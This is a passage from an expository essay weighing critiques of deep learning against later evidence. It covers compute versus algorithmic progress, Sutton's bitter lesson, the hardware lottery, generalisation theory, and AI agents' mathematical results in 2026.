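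- Intuitive physics is an everyday sense of how objects behave. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Adults can judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, and also what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or bumped the table. PhysNet, a network built at Facebook, matched people at predicting whether real towers of two to four blocks would fall, but it needed at least 100,000 training scenes to answer that one question.
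- Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A beginner who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without ever touching one.
- Causal models represent how things come about. Lake and two colleagues had written a program that treated a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After training on five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example as well as people could. People made errors 4 percent of the time on this test, and the best convolutional networks, with the same training, 23 percent.

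They added two ingredients that make learning fast. One is building new concepts out of familiar parts, and the other is using experience from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. They took no position on whether people are born with these abilities or acquire them, and thought neural networks might develop them too.

### How the optimists answered

The optimists saw deep learning's reliance on data and computing power as a strength. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues predicted that it would have many more successes because it needed very little engineering by hand, so it could easily take advantage of more data and faster machines. Pinker later cited the same reliance as a reason for doubt.

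Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) replied to Lake and colleagues in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, but they wanted machines to learn these models with as little hand-design as possible. Physics and psychology are mature sciences, so a programmer knows roughly what to build in, but nobody has a comparable theory of conversation or Japanese cuisine. They also questioned the comparison on handwritten characters, because the people who gave the program its pen strokes had relied on a lifetime of experience, which was also a kind of pretraining.

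This is a good argument against building everything in by hand, but it does not show that networks will learn what the designers leave out. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledged that learning more from limited data was still a key challenge. They pointed out that researchers had considerably reduced the amount of data the DQN needed since 2015, and thought it too early to dismiss such methods.

By 2021, the best-known optimists had accepted much of the criticism. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that current systems needed far more examples or trials than people do, handled changed conditions less well, and did best at perception. They expected scaling to improve the systems greatly, but not to fix these weaknesses by itself. Bengio made the same point in *Yoshua Bengio Wants Neural Nets That Reason*, where he called for models that can discover high-level concepts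 and reason with them.

Marcus claimed in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that Bengio was now saying much the same as he had. That was fair as far as the limits of deep learning were concerned, but they disagreed about the solution. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, while Bengio and his co-authors wanted neural networks alone to do what symbolic systems do. The Next Web (2021) quotes Bengio as saying that some people think certain problems require classical symbolic AI, "but our work suggests otherwise".

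### From the systems of 2018 to the method

Pinker's premises describe the systems of one period, so they don't establish the part of his conclusion that covers the techniques behind them. Later systems built with the same techniques may do better. No deep network had won the ImageNet contest by 2011, for example, but one won it in 2012. To extend the criticism to the techniques, a critic has to show that the systems' faults come from something every system trained this way must share.

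Marcus argued that the faults had persisted. In 1997 his networks failed to generalise beyond their training examples, and in 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a related failure in much newer networks. The problem persisted through two decades of technical change, which is evidence that the method itself is at fault. But in both cases the researchers trained networks from scratch on a single artificial task, so the cause may have been the limited training instead.

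Lake and colleagues suspected that the training method itself might never produce the missing ingredients, however much data it used. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights of a network whose structure is fixed, whereas evolution could also change the structure of the brain. But they noted that researchers keep inventing new structures for networks. Pinker remarked that size is not enough, but he did not explain why training could not supply the engineering he thought necessary.

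Pinker's conditions also turned out to be less restrictive than they looked. Predicting the next word of a text has a well-defined input and output, an enormous training set and an immediate, precise measure of success, yet the text can be about anything. Marcus had argued in his Edge talk that deep learning could not master language because it would need sentences labelled with their meanings, and paying linguists to label them is expensive, but language models do not need those labels. Reasoning models, which developers also train by gradient descent, now work through problems in long sequences of steps, so the condition about stepwise reasoning was not a permanent limit either.

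How much this counts against the critics depends partly on what they meant by deep learning. Marcus defined it as a technique for classifying patterns, which was only its main use at the time. In a footnote, he set aside other uses as less popular and outside the scope of his article. One of these was learning probability distributions, which is what language models do. His criticisms may be right about the classifiers of 2018 but not apply to later systems, so each needs to be tested again on those systems.

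## Whether the advances came from new ideas or from more data and faster chips

Pinker attributed many of deep learning's successes to "the brute-force power of faster chips and Bigger Data" rather than to a better understanding of intelligence. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), James Somers suspected that the boom might be the end of a revolution rather than its beginning, because nearly every recent advance depended on backpropagation, which had become popular in 1986.

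"Brute force" can mean several things. In the Edge talk, Marcus pointed out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, considered a great many positions, whereas speech recognition needs a lot of data. Pinker also includes the computing power used in training, which is the easiest of these to measure.

### An old method

The first neural networks, built in the 1950s, had no hidden layers. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks can compute only very simple functions. These networks cannot even detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Hidden layers remove this limit, but nobody in the field knew how to train them, and most researchers gave up on neural networks.

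The calculation they needed was emerging elsewhere. Control engineers used the chain rule similarly in the early 1960s, Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for computer programs in 1970, and Paul Werbos suggested applying it to neural networks in the 1970s. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, has long complained that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams get credit that belongs to these predecessors. Hinton agrees that others invented the method first and says that the 1986 paper showed what it could learn. Convolutional networks are old too. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), they date from 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

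Somers was therefore right about the age of the method, but later systems also needed ideas that the 1986 paper did not contain. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, rescales the numbers passing through a layer to keep them in a steady range during training. Residual connections, from the same year, add a layer's input to its output, which helps error signals reach the early layers of a very deep network. Somers regarded most such changes as engineering, "even tinkering". One way to judge their importance is by how much computing they saved.

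### How fast computing grew

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier pace multiplies computation by about 50 and the later pace by about a million. The earlier trend is less certain because it rests on only 19 systems.

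The growth has continued. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold.

Faster chips explain only a small part of the roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute. The performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold figure. Most of the growth has come from companies spending more money to buy more chips and run them for longer.

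### How much better algorithms saved

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic progress by counting the operations needed to train image networks from different years to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had. It took 4 passes through the images instead of 90, and each pass required half as much computation. Over the same seven years, Moore's law made chips about 11 times more efficient.

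Hernandez and Brown attributed the savings in computation to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between units, automatic searches for better designs, and better choices of network size. The savings came faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computation.

They also estimated the combined effect of the two kinds of progress by 2018. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much computation as in 2012, and each operation accomplished as much as 25 had before. These gains multiply, so the total is 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million. Counting doublings is a fair way to divide this total, because the doublings from each gain can be added together. The table also shows the contribution of faster chips separately, assuming that chip speed doubled every two years.

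| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2018 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 8 | 3.0 | 13% |
| More chips and longer training | 37,500 | 15.2 | 67% |
| Better algorithms | 25 | 4.6 | 20% |
| Total | 7,500,000 | 22.8 | 100% |

By these numbers, new ideas contributed more than faster chips, but much less than using more chips for longer. The shares depend heavily on the inputs. Sevilla and colleagues thought the trend behind the 300,000 figure was too steep because it was based on few systems and treated two trends as one. If computation had doubled every six months, the algorithms' share would be 28 percent.

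Hernandez and Brown also thought their method underestimated the contribution of algorithms, because it counts savings in computation only after some system has first achieved a result. Enlarging the network that played Atari games until it matched AlphaGo at Go, for example, might have taken a thousand or more times as much computation. If such uncounted savings amounted to another factor of 100, the algorithms' share would be 38 percent.

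*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance about as much as using 22,000 times more computation would have, while actual computation grew about a millionfold. The paper attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement between pairs of models to scaling, and the rest to algorithms.

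Algorithms also contributed relatively less over time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, similarly calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research to follow.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Ho and colleagues treated an algorithmic improvement as multiplying efficiency by the same factor in models of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the computation. Together, they made a small transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted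 a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Its advantage grew with scale because its errors fell faster with each increase in computation. Extrapolating the trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest training runs used, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and a better division of computation between larger networks and more text account for 88 percent of this gain, counted in doublings.

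It is hard to say what share of progress came from ideas, because the gain from new algorithms depends on the computing power available. About a decade of new algorithms brought a gain of perhaps twentyfold with the computing power of a small experiment, but a gain of thousands of times with that of a typical notable model in 2023. Because ideas and chips each increase the benefit of the other, a laboratory that had only one of them would have got much less than half of the total benefit.

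The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a similar extrapolation from the same experiments heroic. Even if the trend holds, scaling up may be what led researchers to develop algorithms that work best at large scale, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests.

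Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is better data, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the two. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that Patel and Han published in September 2026. They took public training recipes and public text collections from different years and trained small language models on every combination. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the improvement in the text came from filtering, for example with a classifier that predicts which pages will help a model, so "Bigger Data" describes only part of the improvement.

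Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Its main value was to make very large training runs possible, since without it gradients can grow out of control or machines can run out of memory. Reasoning models also fall outside all these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a calculation that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although such models cost more to run.

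Pinker was right that scale contributed more than new ideas to the measured gains. But the increase in scale came mostly from more spending, not faster chips, and it would have produced much smaller gains with the algorithms of 2012.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thought that reliance on computing power was a strength. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, began with the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, in which case human knowledge is almost the only way to do better. Over slightly more than the length of a typical project, however, far more computation becomes available. Sutton then made four claims about the history of AI:

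1. Researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The first claim is easy to support, and the hand-designed image descriptions used before deep learning are one example. The second claim is too strong. Koehn and colleagues built linguistic knowledge into their translation system by restricting it to grammatical phrases, and the translations immediately got worse.

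Sutton supported the third and fourth claims with examples from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Because Sutton picked fields in which search and learning had already won, the examples show that the pattern is common but do not establish that it is universal.

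Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. If he is right, this answers Pinker, because a method that needs little understanding of intelligence can keep improving while researchers still lack it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. The main objection, which KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) summarises and the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson also made, is that Sutton's examples of success without human knowledge contain a great deal of it. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Even programs that search automatically for better network designs combine components that people invented. Deep Blue judged chess positions by features that its designers had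 chosen, with advice from grandmasters.

Sutton had acknowledged that modern vision systems build in convolution, so the disagreement is partly about how much built-in knowledge is too much. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which drops most of what convolution builds in. Trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images alone, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after pretraining on 300 million images it did better. The built-in assumptions had substituted for data and stopped being useful once there was enough of it. Sutton would expect this result, although the transformer was itself a new idea.

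Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing down, but computing has kept getting cheaper, with chip performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year. The harder problem for Sutton is that training budgets have grown much faster than prices have fallen. Falling prices can keep helping a method without anyone spending more, but most of the recent growth in computing used for training came from companies that chose to spend more.

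### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that deep learning won because it happened to suit one particular kind of chip, whereas Sutton argues that it won because it makes good use of computation in general. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions largely one after another, and data reaches them through a narrow channel from memory. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that could all be done at once. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these were designed mainly for logic programming, and the ones made for neural networks had too few buyers to survive. Software was also an obstacle, because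 most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

Graphics cards, though not designed for neural networks, reduced the hardware needed to train them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics cards.

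Hooker's history explains well why neural networks succeeded so late, but it is weaker evidence that they succeeded only because of the chips. Symbolic AI had suitable languages and most of the field's attention from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and it still did not produce good general speech or image recognition. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also count against the idea that hardware alone decided which methods won. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs by the number of operations, not by speed, so the transformer's advantage there was not simply that it runs well on graphics cards. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and a neglected design may look worse than it is because few people have tuned it.

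Success can also lead to hardware that favors the successful approach. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* explains that deep learning combines a small number of operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, so engineers can build specialized chips for them. Ideas that need other operations are then at a growing disadvantage. Capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolution, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics cards and Google's AI chips. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so few companies would make one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips made for transformers could similarly hold back alternatives, such as models that produce text by gradually refining a noisy draft.

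*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips. It is unknown whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to settle.

### Success without a theory

A method can contain many new ideas and still lack a theory that explains why it works. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto told Somers that deep learning resembled engineering before physics. In his example, one person's bridge falls down, the next stands because it has pillars, and then everybody builds pillars.

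Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made the complaint famous in December 2017, in a speech accepting an award at the field's main conference. He said machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metals, dyes and glass, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought this approach was acceptable for sharing photographs but not for health care, and he asked for more simple experiments that isolate why a technique works. One of his examples was batch normalisation. Researchers said it worked by reducing shifts in the numbers each layer receives, but nobody had shown this was the reason.

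LeCun answered publicly that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers built telescopes before anyone had a full theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that demanding theory had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked. This is a strong argument against the view that a method without a theory must be a dead end. But steam boilers also exploded, so it does not answer Rahimi's point about safety.

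Earlier that year, *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) had shown how large the gap in theory was. Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. Standard image networks still learned the assigned label for every training image. On new images they did no better than chance, because the labels they had learned had no relation to the images. On ImageNet, a network learned the random labels of more than 95 percent of its training images.

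The result undermined the usual explanation of generalisation. According to that explanation, a model that can fit only a limited range of patterns is unlikely to fit its training data by accident, so a good fit suggests that the pattern is real. These networks could fit anything, yet they generalised well when the labels were correct. The standard remedies for overfitting did not explain this either, because switching them off lowered accuracy on real labels by only a few percentage points.

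Networks do more than memorise. Arpit and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks trained on real data tend to learn simple patterns first, and that they learn real data differently from noise.

Part of the explanation is that training favors some of the weights that fit over others. For example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the two-weight unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and a target of 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always arrives at 0.4 and 0.2, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Small weights make the output change less when the inputs change, which often helps on new cases. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for linear models and some simple networks.

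Belkin and colleagues described a related effect, called double descent, in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and beyond that size it often falls again. A larger model has more ways to fit the data, and training can produce a smoother fit.

Researchers have also explained Rahimi's example, batch normalisation. In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues added the shifts that the technique was supposed to prevent, and the networks still trained well. They found that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights are adjusted, so training can safely take larger steps.

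Theorists can describe the whole course of training for extremely wide networks. But in the best-understood case the hidden features barely change, so the theory leaves out the feature learning that makes deep networks useful. Practice still depends heavily on trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using plain stochastic gradient descent with batches of more than 128 examples. They also cite a 2025 study in which other researchers found settings that made plain gradient descent work almost as well as the usual method.

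## Whether the systems are narrow

In his 2019 essay, Pinker called each AI system an "idiot savant", meaning that its skill hardly carried over to other problems. A critic who calls AI narrow may mean that a trained network does only one task, that engineers need a new design for every task, or that a system cannot take up a task nobody prepared it for. The last limitation matters most for general intelligence, because a machine could have a thousand separate skills and still fail at a task that requires another one.

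### The game-playing systems

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN used one network design to play 49 Atari games. It took in the last four screen images and estimated the future score for each joystick action. On 29 of the games, it reached at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's score. But DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game, so the network that played Breakout well would have played Pong badly.

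AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, was much more specialised. One of its networks learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions in human games before the program played against itself. Another estimated who would win, and the program's look-ahead search used both networks. The programmers also supplied facts that matter only in Go, such as how many empty points adjoined each group of stones.

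AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm, starting with only the rules and random moves, and without using human games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. The four hours are less impressive given that 5,000 of Google's AI chips were producing practice games simultaneously.

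MuZero (2019) could plan ahead without being given the rules, except for which moves were legal in the actual position. It turned the current board or screen into a list of numbers, and learned to predict how a move would change that list, what reward would follow and who was likely to win. To plan, it predicted the list that would follow a move, then the list that would follow another move from there, and so on. MuZero matched or beat AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

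| System | One trained network does several tasks | Engineers can reuse the design | Takes up a new task without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | No | Yes, for 49 Atari games | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | No | Only with large changes | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Yes, for three board games | No |
| MuZero (2019) | No | Yes, for three board games and 57 Atari games | No |

In four years, DeepMind made the method much more general, but each trained network still played only one game, so Pinker's description of these systems was accurate. Training one network on many tasks only partly solves the problem. DeepMind trained Gato (2022) on 604 control tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm, and it reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of them. But Gato learned these tasks from demonstrations, so its breadth came mostly from advance training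 on each one.

### Few-shot learning and GPT-3

Language models changed this because a user can describe a new task in the text that the model reads. Suppose the text gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the fourth word, so a network that predicts text well will translate it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning when the text contains several examples, one-shot learning when it contains one, and zero-shot learning when it contains only an instruction.

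*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether one language model could do many tasks after being shown a few examples of each. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Until then, developers had usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task, often on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in GPT-3's input, between 10 and 100 for most tasks, or as many as fitted within its limit of 2,048 tokens. They tested it on more than two dozen datasets.

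| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Restoring a word with stray symbols between its letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backward | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3's trivia score matched or beat those of systems fine-tuned for that kind of test, but in 2020 a general system usually did worse than a specialized one. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

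It is unclear from the scores whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had met in training, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged. Answering trivia questions looks like recognition, since the facts must already be in the weights and examples add little. Removing stray symbols from words looks more like learning, because few web pages contain this exercise and the score rose eightfold with examples. For three-digit addition, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 test problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. Marcus had used a similar example, the invented word "schmister", to show what people could do and deep learning could not.

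GPT-3 learned about many domains at once, from the same text and with the same training objective, whereas Pinker had argued that a real intelligent system must learn about the world "one domain at a time". He was right that reading the internet does not make a system omniscient, but a system can fall far short of omniscience and still not be narrow.

Two years later, OpenAI made its models easier to instruct by training them further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the models' own answers. Testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

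### The agents of 2026

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The model writes a command, such as one to search for a document or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next step. This loop can continue for days, and many copies of the model can work on different parts of a problem.

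In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that this took 11 days with limited human guidance, although people had expected such work to take years. The same month, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that they took 88 hours and stresses how much human research came before. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were pursuing a rival solution, based on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

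After Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run an independent check on his university's servers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also describes a guide for human readers that he wrote with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Finding, checking and explaining a proof are all mathematical tasks, but they require quite different kinds of work. Products sold for general use helped with all three, and nobody had to design a new network for each.

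It is harder to tell how well such models handle unfamiliar tasks, because their developers prepare them for so many. A model that writes a good contract may have trained on thousands of contracts. But that does not make it narrow in the way AlphaGo was, since a user can ask it for an unusual contract and then for a poem.

### Well-defined inputs and outputs

Pinker's first condition was that AI works only on problems with well-defined inputs and outputs. Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems, show how this changed. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translate the proofs back, and the computation took two to three days.

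A year later, a version of Google's Gemini read the official problems and wrote proofs, both in ordinary language, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The contest's president said the graders found most of its solutions easy to follow.

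An olympiad problem is still stated much more exactly than most requests at work. But users now give language models vague requests, in text or pictures, and can clarify them if the answer misses the point, so the condition no longer holds for the systems as people use them.

### Stepwise and abstract reasoning

Pinker also said that AI succeeded only where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". That condition has failed most clearly. The 2025 olympiad required long chains of reasoning. The Gemini team had, however, prepared its model with extra reinforcement learning on problem solving and theorem proving, a selection of good solutions, and general hints on approaching olympiad problems. The model could explore several lines of argument in parallel and combine them.

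OpenAI's model also scored 35 that year, and five human contestants got full marks, according to Dawn (2025). Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

In July 2026, the Chinese company RedNote's dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems at the maths Olympiad, scoring 42 out of 42. It was the lightest model in its family, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's system also got full marks. GMA News reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved this. The companies received the problems after the human exam.

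An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. All four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Models from several developers had therefore earned perfect scores within days, and most of these companies make general models rather than olympiad systems.

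Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, so solving them is little evidence of research ability. First Proof, a set of research-level questions, is a better test. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right. The Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved five months later.

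The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some easily understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

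Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, chose the approach. He had two different ideas that worked together in a simpler problem, and he steered the work toward a setting that resembled it. One source was Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity has a limited number of zeros, and this limits the number of points.

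Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero "many times over", so Alpöge and Claude imitated this property by applying operations called theta lifts one after another. Claude proposed using about √X steps for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge said this was one of tens of such moments. He had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, and by his own account Claude was well ahead of him by the end. He published the proof before he understood all of it.

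Claude and Alpöge also wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Alpöge's guidance mattered, so the proof does not show that Claude would have found a promising approach alone. But a system that supplies steps beyond an expert's knowledge in such a proof is reasoning abstractly by any ordinary standard.

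### Precise measures of success

Pinker's condition about immediate and precise measures of success has held up better. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score a proof or a program, so developers can let a model try millions of times. A wedding plan is hard to score automatically, and it is carried out only once. Automatic checks also help after training, since an agent can test its own work and discard what fails.

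The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this. In the weekly AI newsletter *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that proofs kept coming "fast and furious", but called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Williams raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison because the subject is the same and only the ease of checking differs. Within five days of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers and Claude had cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. At every stage, a computer could confirm that the shorter version still proved the same theorems.

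Claude was far better at making the proof correct than at explaining it clearly in English, though two days is very little time to explain such a proof, and human experts would have found it hard too. Claude produced a text of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem was the trivial fact that a number different from one half is either larger or smaller than one half. Alpöge decided to release only the Lean code. Rubinstein's guide was 265 pages long by 22 November, but it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright.

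AI has also succeeded at tasks without a precise measure of success. People's rankings of answers are slow to collect, inconsistent and partly a matter of taste, yet OpenAI used them to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Gemini wrote its 2025 olympiad proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Pinker's condition is therefore no longer an absolute limit on what AI can do, but it is still a good guide to where AI improves fastest.

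### Environments that change

The rules of chess stayed the same for AlphaZero, but an agent's surroundings can change during a task. A web page may have moved, or a colleague may have edited a file. The agent can read about the change and adjust its plan, so such changes are not a general barrier. Agents have more difficulty with what researchers call continual learning, which means getting permanently better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does over several months.

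The obvious method is to keep training the network on its latest experiences, but this can destroy old skills. For example, the two-weight unit from earlier, with weights of 0.62 and −0.24, correctly outputs 1 for inputs of 2 and 1. Suppose a new task requires an output of 1 for inputs of 4 and 1. If gradient descent trains the unit on this new example alone, the weights settle at about 0.33 and −0.31. The unit then gets the new example right, but its output for the old one falls from 1 to 0.34. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both right, but gradient descent finds them only if the training also includes the old example.

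A neural network trained on a new task often loses skill at earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, but this takes a lot of computation when the old data includes much of the internet. Another is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In 2017, DeepMind researchers used this method, called elastic weight consolidation, to teach one network ten Atari games in sequence. The network kept much of its earlier skill but did not play as well as ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

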